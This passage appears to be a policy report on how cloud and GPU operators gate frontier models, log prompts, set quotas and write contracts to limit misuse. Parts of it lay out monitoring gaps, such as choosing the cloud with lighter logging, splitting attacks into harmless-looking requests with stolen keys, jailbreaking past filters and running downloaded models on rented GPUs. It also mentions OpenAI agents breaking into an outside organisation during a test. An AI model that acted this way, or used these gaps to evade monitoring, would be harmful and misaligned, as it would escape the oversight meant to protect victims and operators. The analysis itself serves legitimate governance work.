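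An operator could also restrict access to confidential computing. The start-up with patients' records has a good reason to want it and could show evidence of its work. If a new customer asks for a powerful model with loose filters and wants nobody to see the requests, but gives no reason, the operator should probably refuse that combination.

### What separate pools of GPUs cost

Suppose an operator has three groups of customers, each needing 300 GPUs on average. Each group's demand varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 60, so on most days a group needs between 240 and 360. To avoid turning customers away, the operator keeps a reserve of two standard deviations.

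If each group has its own pool, each pool needs 300 + 2 × 60 = 420 GPUs, and the three together need 1,260.

If the groups share one pool, average demand is 900. The standard deviation of the total is not 180, because a busy day for one group is often a quiet day for another. For independent groups it is

√(60² + 60² + 60²) ≈ 104,

so the shared pool needs 900 + 2 × 104 ≈ 1,108 GPUs. Separate pools need 152 more, which is about 14%.

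This doesn't improve service for customers in the separate pools. If demand follows a bell curve, each group's pool is too small about 2.3% of the time, and so is the shared pool. At the $9.50 an hour that Nebius charges for a B300, the operator would earn more than $12 million a year from 152 GPUs if it could keep them rented.

The result assumes that the groups' demand is independent. If they all work office hours in the same time zone, their demand will rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of groups, the shared pool would need about 1,194 GPUs, and separation would require less than 6% more. If demand were perfectly correlated, the shared pool would need 1,260 GPUs, the same as separate pools.

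Dividing the customers more finely requires more GPUs. Suppose each group consists of four independent smaller groups, each needing 75 GPUs on average with a standard deviation of 30. Twelve separate pools would need 12 × (75 + 60) = 1,620 GPUs, 46% more than one shared pool.

Separating only the doubtful customers takes far fewer extra GPUs. If they need 30 GPUs on average with a standard deviation of 20, their own pool would need 70. Everyone else would need about 1,074. The total of 1,144 is about 3% more than sharing everything would require. An operator worried mainly about strangers attacking other tenants could put new accounts in a small pool and leave most of the cluster shared.

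The operator can also avoid fixed pools by giving a server to one tenant one day and another the next, as long as it clears the server in between. This keeps most of the benefit of sharing, though the operator loses the time spent clearing servers and the use of GPUs that customers rent but don't need.

### What isolation adds against misuse

Isolation makes misuse easier to trace. If 20 tenants share a server and an internet address, a complaint about scam emails could concern any of them, and the operator needs detailed logs to find the sender. If the scammer has its own server and address, the billing record is enough to identify it. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes similar tracing in a harmless case. Researchers had found more than 2,000 servers that exposed GPU measurements to the internet, 71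 of them at Voltage Park. The company confirmed that its customers had set up all 71, and its security team contacted those affected.

Tracing only leads to an account, though, which may be false or stolen.

Separation also makes telemetry more useful, because the operator can compare readings from a GPU with a customer's declaration only if that customer has the GPU to itself.

Separate networks let the operator set different rules for which addresses each tier may contact. A trial customer might be limited to downloading software and models from a short list of sites, while an established company could serve the public. The operator should enforce these rules where tenants cannot reach them. A customer with a whole server controls its operating system and could switch off rules set there, so the rules belong on network equipment outside the server. If tenants share a server, one that breaks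 out of its container may be able to remove its own restrictions.

Isolation also lets an operator suspend one tenant without harming the others. If strangers share a GPU, stopping one of them may mean resetting the chip, which ends everyone's work on it. If a suspected customer has its own server, the operator can cut the internet connection and let the job continue while it questions the customer. An honest customer might then lose an afternoon of internet access but keep three weeks of training. The operator can also preserve the disks in case the customer's answers are unsatisfactory and the police want evidence.

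Being able to suspend a customer this gently should make an operator more willing to act on weak evidence, because a mistake does the customer less harm.

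## What do AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft do to restrict their most capable models?

AWS runs models for its customers through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry. All three restrict access to some models and keep records of some requests.

The rules changed often in 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, counted 13 material changes to AWS's terms in 115 days from May. The latest rules described below are as of November 2026 for AWS and Google Cloud, and as of 11 June 2026 for Microsoft, whose rules may have changed since.

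### From an invitation list to a public model

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Bedrock began offering Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but only to an initial list of organisations. The model could find serious flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. AWS and Anthropic gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and maintainers of open-source software, so that these groups could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On the same day, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Mythos Preview* that Google Cloud was offering the model to a select group of its customers.

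Access was gated, as Microsoft had done with Azure OpenAI, and depended mainly on the customer's work. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. An operator can partly check this purpose, because a company that maintains a widely used program can easily prove that it does.

On 9 June, after the general public had waited nine weeks, AWS (2026) released Claude Fable 5 to all customers. It had the abilities of the Mythos models and safety classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as harmful so that the service can block them. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, went to the small group that already had Mythos Preview.

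From then on, the two tiers differed more in their filters than in the model. A member of the public who found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the filters) would have something close to Mythos 5. The filters were therefore a weaker barrier than the invitation list, though they let many honest companies use the model for ordinary work.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again by 1 September, when AWS (2026) released the next pair on the same pattern, with Fable 5.1 open to everyone and Mythos 5.1, which kept its full abilities in hacking and biology, open to a limited group. Anthropic added a third pair, version 5.2, on 9 November.

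### Rules that follow the model

Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed all six of these models on 24 November 2026. A Covered Model is substantially more capable than earlier versions of Claude and creates more risk if misused. Anthropic applies the same policy to Covered Models wherever customers use them, including on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. By default, the provider keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Zero data retention, under which nobody stores a customer's text once the model has answered, is not normally available.

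Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, explains why the company wants to keep records of exchanges. The most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. The campaigns to copy Claude support this argument, because most of their requests looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic also wants the records to spot thieves who use an honest company's credentials.

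The model's developer sets the tier, and the cloud company applies it. InfoQ points out that Anthropic, not AWS, decided on the 30-day rule. A customer therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying the same Claude model from another cloud, though the clouds apply it slightly differently.

### AWS

As late as 3 June 2026, abuse detection on Bedrock was fully automatic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said then that no person reviewed customers' text and that Bedrock did not store it. AWS could share statistics from its classifiers with a model's developer, but not what customers wrote.

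Six days later, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have employees read them. By November, AWS had taken over this work, storing the text itself and not passing it to model developers, according to the 4 November version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

How much traffic AWS stores depends on the model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it, and may have employees read whatever a classifier flags. As of 23 November, AWS's *Data retention* also covers Fable 5.2, and its looser wording would allow AWS to review any request. For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It exempts the OpenAI models that anyone can download, which is sensible because a criminal could run those elsewhere. It stores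 nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

Bedrock makes the customer agree before it logs anything from Fable. Each account or project has a data retention setting, and Bedrock rejects requests to Fable unless that setting permits human review. Administrators can also stop anyone in their organisation from choosing an option that permits it. This is mainly a privacy control, but it can also limit the misuse of stolen keys. If a company allows Fable in only one project, Bedrock will reject Fable requests made with a key stolen from another project, unless the key also carries permission to change the setting.

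The terms for Mythos 5 are less clear. As of 11 November, AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* still required customers to opt in to sharing their data with the developer. Twelve days later, AWS called that setting a legacy one and said that it currently shares no content with developers. Either AWS had not updated its Mythos document, or it requires a permission that it does not use. An approved customer should assume that it has consented to sharing and that AWS could start sharing again.

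When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account's address to ask the customer about its use. It may then suspend access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer has broken the terms or does not reply. This works well when a key has been stolen, because the email goes to the real owner, but it also warns a dishonest customer that AWS has noticed the activity.

AWS also treats customers differently based on their record. Each account has a default quota, which AWS may change because of payment history or fraudulent use, among other reasons.

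### Google Cloud

Google Cloud had three sets of rules on 23 November 2026.

Google uses classifiers to look for abuse of its ordinary models. If they find something suspicious, Google may keep the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and ask the customer to explain. Google may suspend a customer who does not deal with the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated. The logging applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default. Until at least August, other customers could apply for an exemption through a form, but by November the form was gone from Google Cloud's published rules.

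The second set covers "Google Frontier Models", so far only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Judging by its name, this version refuses fewer requests about hacking. Google may log prompts and responses, but the logs stay inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Google's software turns the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that a program can compare to find repeated material, and analyses patterns of use. The terms for these models give Google no right to have people read the logs. Customers on the online terms still face human review of flagged prompts because their general terms allow it, but customers with a Master Agreement do not.

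The third and strictest set applies to other companies' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". These include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer scan them with automated tools, and Google's employees may read flagged prompts. Google mentions no exemption for customers with a Master Agreement, but some developers grant zero data retention to projects they approve. Google also requires anyone who uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share the data with Anthropic. AWS no longer requires this.

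In a July version of its general terms, Google promises that Google Cloud will not store prompts outside a customer's account without permission. Customers give that permission by accepting the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July. They must accept it once for each project before they can turn on any of these models on Google Cloud. The person who accepts needs a particular administrative permission and must confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation. Acceptance overrides the customer's earlier choices about logging and lasts as long as the project. Google must give 30 days' notice before it applies these rules to a generally available feature.

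A company can limit its exposure by separating its work into projects. For example, it might accept the addendum for a project where programmers look for flaws in its code, and keep its lawyers' work in another that uses older models. It can also restrict the permission to a few administrators.

The addendum also requires resellers that sell Advanced AI to customers outside Google's online terms to impose equivalent duties on those customers. Separately, Anthropic bans some resellers, and Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, as of 30 November, warns that customers cannot enable Claude if such a reseller manages their billing account. These rules close the official route, but they would probably do little against false accounts like those behind the alleged copying of Claude, because those accounts would look like separate customers in the billing records.

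The most carefully targeted rule concerns Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Secure.com's *What is a Cyber Verification Program (CVP)?* explains that Anthropic's most capable models block requests that look like high-risk hacking. This can interrupt security teams who do the same work for defence, so they can apply to the programme to keep their work unblocked. On Google Cloud, a customer in the programme switches on a setting for Claude Opus 4.7 or later, or Sonnet 5 or later. While the setting is on, Google logs everything, as it does for Fable. The addendum does not apply when the customer uses the same models without the setting.

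Here, monitoring increases only when a customer is allowed to do something more dangerous, regardless of the customer's size. Such a rule would suit the security firm with eight GPUs.

### Microsoft

Microsoft used to restrict access to almost everything and now restricts only exceptions. In July 2025, it still listed all of Azure OpenAI as a "Limited Access" service. Customers had to register with an email address from their organisation, choose a use from a list and keep to it. Only "managed" customers, those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, were eligible. Microsoft was not accepting requests to become a managed customer, although it invited other customers to apply in case a special programme could admit them.

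By 11 June 2026, Microsoft had opened its models to all Azure customers except where it indicated otherwise. Some models or model versions remain Limited Access, and customers must register and meet Microsoft's criteria to use them.

Microsoft calls its filters guardrails and lets all customers adjust how strict they are. Customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to change abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers such requests only from customers and partners that an account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme. For some advanced models, it may set stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. Google leaves more to customers, who are solely responsible under its general terms for using, modifying or ignoring the safety filters that Google Cloud provides.

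Anthropic's rules for Covered Models also apply on Microsoft's platform. According to Anthropic, an Azure subscription with access to a Covered Model cannot have zero data retention. A hospital that uses older Claude models under zero retention would apparently need a separate subscription to try Fable.

### The rules side by side

| Operator and models | Date of rules | What the operator stores | Who may read it | Who can avoid this |
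|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: ordinary Google models | 23 Nov 2026 | Prompts, after a classifier finds something suspicious; up to 90 days | Google employees | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | 23 Nov 2026 | Prompts and responses, in the customer's environment; up to 30 days | Google employees, if a classifier flags a prompt | Customers with a Master Agreement avoid human review but not logging |
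| Google Cloud: other companies' "Advanced AI" | 23 Nov 2026 | All prompts and responses; up to 30 days | Google employees; developers run automated tools | Projects that the developer approves for zero retention |
| AWS: OpenAI models, except downloadable ones | 4 Nov 2026 | Flagged traffic; up to 30 days | Automated checks only | Eligible customers who ask |
| AWS: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 4 and 23 Nov 2026 | All traffic; up to 30 days | AWS employees | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 Dec 2026 |
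| AWS: Claude Mythos 5, for approved customers | 11 Nov 2026 | Unclear; customers must consent to sharing with the developer | Unclear | Anthropic's zero-retention offer names only the Fable models |
| Microsoft: models open to all Azure customers | 11 June 2026 | Prompts and outputs; normally up to 30 days | Microsoft | Account-team customers and members of eligible programmes, with approval |
| Microsoft: Limited Access models, for approved customers | 11 June 2026 | Normally the same | Microsoft | The same, with approval |

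### Do the tiers follow the risk?

The strictest rules for Claude apply to the most capable models. Only approved partners can use Anthropic's Mythos models. Its Fable models have filters and 30 days of logs, and its older models have only filters. Sorting requests by model capability is reasonable.

Elsewhere, the tier depends on which cloud a customer uses. Google logs all requests its customers send to GPT Astra, but AWS keeps only the requests to OpenAI's models that a classifier flags. Anthropic argues for keeping everything because dangerous work can consist of many requests that no classifier would flag. If that is true of Claude, it is presumably true of Astra, and an attacker who understood the rules would choose AWS. OpenAI may have good reasons to think its safeguards suffice, but those reasons would apply equally on both clouds.

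Google is also less strict with its own restricted model than with its competitors'. The logs for Argon (Cyber Permissive) stay in the customer's environment, while those for Fable go to storage outside the customer's account. Google's descriptions give no reason to think that Argon, which is built to permit more hacking requests, is less dangerous than a model with strong filters. The logging rules probably differ because Anthropic sets the conditions for its models, while Google can choose its own.

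Other tiers depend on the customer's contract. Google's Master Agreement exempts customers from logging when they use ordinary models, whatever they use them for, and Google attaches no condition about misuse to the exemption. In 2025, independent researchers could not apply to become managed customers of Microsoft, regardless of their record or the evidence they offered.

The scammer who writes to pensioners does not need Fable, because an ordinary model writes good enough emails. Under Google's online terms, a classifier might flag the scammer's prompts, and an employee could then read them. If the scammer worked for a company with a Master Agreement and used its account, Google would by default not keep the prompts, so no one could read them. A scammer who ran a downloaded model on rented GPUs would avoid all of these rules.

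### What logging costs honest customers

Prompts can contain patients' records, unpublished accounts or legal advice. Before June 2026, a company could tell its regulators that nothing it sent to Claude through Bedrock left AWS. InfoQ reports that once Anthropic received copies, regulated customers had to amend data-protection contracts, add Anthropic to their lists of companies that process data for them, and reconsider whether each use was legal. US health-care organisations need a particular contract with any company that handles patients' data, and it was unclear whether the one many had with AWS covered Anthropic. One German user wrote on Reddit that the rule would be "a deal breaker".

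Securosis, a security analyst firm, objected that AWS had given up its role as a neutral broker between customers and developers. According to InfoQ, its analyst Chris Farris complained that AWS heavily publicized the new data-sharing option but hardly mentioned the control that lets a company block it. He also worried that text held by Anthropic would be subject to US legal demands, a particular concern for European customers.

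Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points to a White House executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before their release. It says the 30-day window "lines up" with the order, which associates safety monitoring with government access. This is weak evidence of any connection, and handing over a model for testing is very different from handing over customers' prompts. However, keeping logs does make it possible for a government to demand them.

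Customers can also lose some control over how and where their data is stored. Google Cloud customers who encrypt their data with keys they control cannot use those keys for the abuse logs that Google holds. If an AWS customer lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, AWS stores the text in the region where it processed the request, which may not be where the customer's other data is.

AWS reduced some of the drawbacks for customers by being the one that kept the text, though still for 30 days. Much of the anger in June was about who could read the logs, which is a separate decision from whether to keep them. The June rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans.

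Logging has some benefits for honest customers too. Forrester notes that Anthropic also uses the retained text to reduce false alarms, which helps security teams when the filters keep blocking their legitimate requests.

### Should known customers get lighter monitoring?

The argument for it starts with what an operator already knows about a customer. A bank with a negotiated contract has a verified identity and a reputation to protect, and it can be taken to court. It probably already monitors its own staff for misconduct. Its employees are also better placed to review a suspicious conversation, because the law may restrict who can see it. Anthropic heard this from customers who handle privileged legal material, confidential financial information and reports on drug safety.

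Rare misuse also makes outside review inefficient. Suppose 50,000 employees of a bank use a model and, on average, one of them is malicious. With the error rates from the earlier screening example, the operator's staff would have to read the confidential work of about 500 honest people to have a good chance of finding one wrongdoer.

But the same numbers also count against an exemption. If each employee independently has a one in 50,000 chance of being malicious, the probability that the bank has at least one such employee is

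1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 63%.

This rate is a guess, ten times lower than the one in 5,000 assumed for an operator's customers in the earlier example. Even so, the bank is more likely than not to employ somebody who would misuse the model. A provider that trusts the bank still knows little about each of the 50,000 people using its account, and a large customer also has more passwords and keys to lose. The thieves who broke into Azure's image service used the keys of established companies.

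Commercial pressure is another reason for suspicion, because the customers with the most bargaining power get the exemptions. Anthropic announced its 30-day rule as a safety requirement in June. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from the rule after enterprises objected. A month earlier, according to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy. This does not prove that Anthropic's concession is unsafe, but a small company with an equally good reason for privacy would have had less influence.

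### Logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the traffic. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

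The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable in the meantime. AWS will honour this until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will again keep these customers' traffic for up to 30 days, and it expects the programme to let them hold the logs themselves.

For four months, companies with this exemption have been able to use Anthropic's most capable public models without the records that Anthropic considers necessary to catch its most sophisticated abusers. According to Anthropic, the exemption is for a customer's internal business applications, so it may not cover a public chatbot. The real-time filters still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. But someone who stole one of these companies' keys could split an attack into harmless-looking requests, and neither AWS nor Anthropic would have the text to piece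 the attack together afterwards.

If the permanent system works as Anthropic describes, it should deal with that thief. The bank would receive the warning, see that none of its employees had sent the requests, and cancel the key. The system should also help against a malicious employee, unless that employee is the one who reads the warnings.

It is much weaker against a customer whose managers approve of the misuse, because the warnings go to those managers. A fraudster with a shell company is unlikely to be eligible, but a large, well-known organisation might be. Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military unit concerned a customer of this kind. If that unit had been using a system like this one, it would have received the warnings about its own work.

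## What rules apply to customers who rent raw GPUs or use public research clusters?

A scammer who runs a downloaded model on eight rented GPUs avoids the logging that cloud companies apply to their managed models. Commercial operators that rent out bare machines rely mainly on their contracts, which normally include an acceptable use policy listing what customers may not do, and on deciding how many GPUs each customer gets. Public research centres usually review each project before it starts.

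### What the policies forbid

The big cloud providers' policies are short. AWS (2021) bans illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. Google Cloud has nine prohibitions for all its services and explicitly mentions phishing and viruses. As of August 2026, Microsoft also bans cryptocurrency mining.

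CoreWeave, a specialised GPU provider, sets more detailed rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) covers Ponzi schemes, impersonation and forged email headers, and bans mining and security research on its machines without written permission. Read literally, it also stops customers from connecting to any computer they lack "express permission" to communicate with, which would rule out most ordinary use of the internet. A clause that broad lets CoreWeave object to almost anyone, but customers can't learn much from it about what CoreWeave will actually object to. Fluidstack, a smaller provider, bans use for any unlawful purpose in its *Acceptable Use* (2025).

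The scam against pensioners breaks all of these policies, but those of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and CoreWeave have no clause on training or altering an AI model to make it dangerous. AWS and CoreWeave last updated theirs in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google's omission isn't explained by age, because Google revised its policy at least twice between the version in Google Cloud (2025) and that of June 2026, and the list is the same in both. Google does write rules for individual products. For example, customers of its mapping service may not use it to assist the unlawful use of weapons.

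Microsoft has a code of conduct for AI and may run classifiers to enforce it, but both apply to Microsoft's own AI services and would not normally cover a model that a customer installs on a rented machine. Microsoft also protects itself from competitors by banning customers, with some exceptions, from using its generative AI services to produce training data for models that closely resemble its own.

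This gap matters only when a customer has made something dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. For example, a customer might train a downloaded model to give detailed help with making a pathogen, and publish the model. That may be legal in some places, and AWS would have to argue that it violated somebody's rights. CoreWeave could cite its ban on content that creates a risk to public health, although the ban appears under a heading about violent and abusive content.

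A ban on removing any model's safeguards would be too broad, since safety researchers remove them to study models, and a hospital may need a model that will discuss overdoses. A narrower clause could forbid training a model to help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Operators would rarely detect a breach themselves, because telemetry does not show what a model is for. But if someone reported a breach, the operator could act without first arguing about whether its general terms applied.

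### Powers to investigate and suspend

CoreWeave reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but accepts no obligation to do so. AWS likewise says it "may" investigate. Operators have a reason to avoid promising more, since a victim could then blame them for failing to investigate.

CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) also reserve the right to read, keep and disclose any information the company reasonably believes it needs to enforce its terms or protect the public. Heim and colleagues found that operators usually allow themselves much narrower exceptions. Under the same terms, CoreWeave promises to access customers' data only as its privacy policy allows, so the right may be narrower than it sounds. Customers can also encrypt their files.

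| Operator | Date of policy | Investigation | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | July 2021 | May investigate any suspected violation | May disable any content or resource that breaks the policy |
| Google Cloud | June 2026 | The policy sets out no procedure | May suspend or terminate the service, as the customer's contract provides |
| Microsoft | August 2026 | The policy sets out no procedure | Only as far as necessary, and normally after notice |
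| CoreWeave | September 2021 | May investigate, with no obligation | May suspend, terminate or block traffic, even if the violation was unintentional |

Under CoreWeave's rule, a university lab whose key is stolen is responsible for whatever the thief does. This is hard on the lab, but it lets CoreWeave stop the thief immediately, without first working out who is to blame.

AWS has a slower procedure for content that breaks the law or AWS's terms, in which it normally notifies the customer and waits two business days before removing the content. This delay is reasonable for a copyrighted photograph on a company's website, but a scammer notified on a Friday could keep going until Tuesday. AWS's acceptable use policy sets no waiting period, however, and would presumably let AWS act sooner.

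When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the policy, it may consider the customer's procedures for preventing abuse. A company that runs a public chatbot on rented GPUs therefore has a reason to filter requests, even though AWS doesn't require a filter.

### How quotas limit new customers

The big clouds restrict new customers who want GPUs mainly through quotas, which limit how much of a resource an account may use. On Google Cloud, the limit can be zero. In *Can't create instances with GPUs*, hydrodog asked whether the cause was a mistake or high demand. A reply quoted Google's rules for free trials, under which customers cannot add GPUs to their machines or ask for a higher quota. Customers who can't get a GPU often can't tell whether the operator has run out or doesn't trust the account.

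Paying customers can face the same limit. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user describes having a quota of zero when they wanted one GPU to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model, at an estimated cost of $35 to $140 a month. The website allowed a new value "between 0 and 0", and an automatic system rejected a request made another way. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, the user miend also got automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff said they could not help because the project was personal and not part of an organisation.

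These are complaints on public forums, and people who got their GPUs without trouble had no reason to post, but they still show what the system checks. Google told another user, Majed, that the account's "service usage history" made it ineligible (*can't access gpus all regions in quotas google cloud*). This test rejects a person with a harmless project and no history, and might admit a criminal who has quietly paid for ordinary services for a year.

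AWS sets lower limits for some new accounts too, according to an AWS text quoted in an older thread, *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*. AWS raises these limits automatically with use, and customers can also ask for increases, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. According to an answer in another thread, *in general how receptive is amazon to service quotas increase requests*, AWS approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones, and may ask what the customer wants the machines for and refuse if the answer is unclear.

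That review is one of the few times anyone might ask a customer renting bare machines what it plans to do with them. It could catch a careless liar. But the evidence for it is a forum user's answer, not AWS's rules, and that answer does not mention misuse. The reviewer may only be checking whether AWS has enough machines and whether the customer will pay.

The operators' stated reasons for quotas support this. Google Cloud says its quotas protect users from unforeseen spikes in usage. According to the reply to Majed, Google's customers pay at the end of the billing cycle, so a new customer could run up a large bill and never pay it, as Charles Parks did.

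Quotas still help against some misuse. If a university lab has never used GPUs and its quota is zero, a thief with the lab's key would have to request an increase before starting any, which might alert the lab. Quotas do much less against a scammer who pays and needs only eight GPUs, or against a thief who steals a heavy user's account. Automatic increases make the problem of stolen accounts worse, because a customer's limit may grow without anyone at the customer's company requesting it. An administrator who wanted a low limit would have to set one separately.

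AWS also has a default restriction aimed at bulk email. According to *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a rented machine can reach only private addresses through port 25, the channel that mail servers use to pass messages to each other. The scammer therefore could not send emails straight from the GPUs to the pensioners' mail providers. They could use another company's mail service instead, but that company might notice thousands of complaints. The restriction probably hinders the scam more than the written ban on spam does, and AWS can apply it without knowing anything about the customer.

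### Specialised providers and small customers

Specialised GPU providers also accept individuals. Nebius (2026) defines a customer as an individual or a legal entity and lists credit cards as a possible payment method. Fluidstack's policy also covers individuals.

CoreWeave's payment terms work as a weak identity check. The company charges bills below $20,000 to the customer's card, but customers must pay larger bills by bank transfer. At the $9.50 an hour that Nebius charges for a B300, an eight-GPU server would reach $20,000 in about 11 days. A customer who used one for a month would need a bank account, and the bank should already have verified the account holder's identity. CoreWeave probably introduced the rule to avoid card fees and disputed payments, but it would also help investigators trace a customer.

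Customers must also state that they are not in a country under US sanctions or on a US list of prohibited parties, but the document doesn't require proof. A false statement still gives CoreWeave a reason to close the account, whatever the customer did with the machines.

### Long contracts for large clusters

Customers who want very large clusters usually negotiate their contracts. These can last for years, partly because providers borrow against them. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its customers had committed to $66.8 billion of future business, up from $15 billion a year earlier, and the average contract had lengthened from four years to five.

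Such a contract can give a large customer far more protection than a small one gets. CoreWeave's May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI bars CoreWeave from suspending the service except in listed cases. These include a law enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator, unpaid bills, agreed maintenance, and events such as natural disasters, but not misuse. Unlawful use of the machines or a breach of the acceptable use policy does not entitle CoreWeave to terminate the contract either.

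CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, which requires OpenAI to cover the cost if a third party brings a claim against CoreWeave over the misuse. The contract's general limit on liability does not apply to this indemnity, so the threat is serious. But the indemnity only pays for harm afterwards and does not let CoreWeave stop it.

OpenAI's agents broke into an outside organisation during a test in 2026, though nothing suggests that CoreWeave's machines were involved. If an OpenAI agent did the same during a test on CoreWeave's machines, the contract as signed would let CoreWeave telephone OpenAI but not cut the connection on its own initiative. CoreWeave would have to wait for OpenAI or the authorities to act.

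There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. OpenAI serves a huge number of people, so a mistaken suspension could do a lot of damage, and CoreWeave sees too little of the work to judge it well. OpenAI also has its own staff to look for misuse. Even so, letting CoreWeave cut one server's internet connection for a few hours, when the server is plainly being used to attack someone, would do OpenAI little harm.

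The contract also restricts monitoring. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and must normally give notice first. It may collect statistics about its own performance, such as uptime and capacity use, but not in enough detail to reveal customer data. CoreWeave could probably still estimate the total FLOP from those statistics. Comparing telemetry with a customer's declared purpose, as Heim and colleagues propose, might breach the contract unless a law required it.

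Not every big customer gets these terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta attaches the public acceptable use policy and makes any violation a breach of contract. CoreWeave can also suspend Meta's service at its discretion to protect its network. The difference may reflect OpenAI's bargaining power or the kind of service each company bought, since OpenAI rents bare machines and Meta's contract also covers software that CoreWeave runs.

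CoreWeave's public terms, by contrast, let the company suspend reserved machines as soon as it discovers a serious violation. It can then cancel the order and rebill the time already used at its higher on-demand rates. The scammer with eight GPUs is therefore much easier to remove than OpenAI. An operator that sorted customers by the harm they could do would want at least as much power over the customer with the largest cluster, but commercial importance seems to have decided the terms here.

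### How public research clusters differ

Public research clusters mostly allocate computing time by project. A researcher applies with a description of the work, and successful projects get a limited amount of computing for a limited period. Examples of these clusters are Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol; the US government's pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR); and the machines of EuroHPC, a European partnership that funds shared supercomputers.

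Approving a project differs from approving an account in three ways that matter for misuse. A project's award runs out and the researcher has to explain the next one, whereas an account keeps its quota even if its owner changes plans. The application names a person and usually an institution that can discipline them. Someone also reads the project's purpose before the work begins, which a commercial cloud may never do for a customer who wants eight GPUs.

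A public centre with more applicants than machines also loses nothing by refusing one, because it can give the computing time to someone else, whereas CoreWeave would lose years of revenue by ending a large contract.

The review's effect on misuse depends on what the centre asks its reviewers. A reviewer who judges only scientific merit might rate a drug-design model highly without considering that somebody could also use it to search for poisons. The centre could add a question about how somebody might misuse the results, and send the few worrying answers to a specialist. Most proposals, such as one to simulate the climate, would need no further attention.

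Nationality checks, unless export controls require them, would be as crude a filter here as sorting by country is on a commercial cloud.

Review also ends before the computing starts. A researcher could win time for one project and use it for another, and the operator would have as much trouble telling the two projects apart as a commercial cloud does. A student in the group might also share a password. The limited award at least caps how much computing time could be misused in either case.

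If a commercial cloud with 100,000 customers required a proposal from each one, and each proposal took two hours to read, reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. If only the 1% of customers who wanted more than 64 GPUs had to apply, one person could review the proposals in a year. But that would miss the scammer and anyone else who needs few GPUs.

### One server and a thousand GPUs

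To rent one eight-GPU server, a customer may need only a name, a working payment method and a statement that it is not under sanctions. A large cloud provider may also require a record of paid bills or an explanation of what the server is for. The scammer can provide all of these, but the person working on the Korean speech model may not be able to.

A thousand GPUs at Nebius's hourly price would cost about $83 million a year, though a customer that committed to that much would probably get a discount. Such a customer mainly has to prove that it can pay. CoreWeave's contract requires OpenAI to give warning if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. OpenAI must also confirm that it has identified itself accurately, complies with US sanctions and will not pass the service on in breach of them. None of these confirmations concerns what OpenAI's models will be able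 to do.

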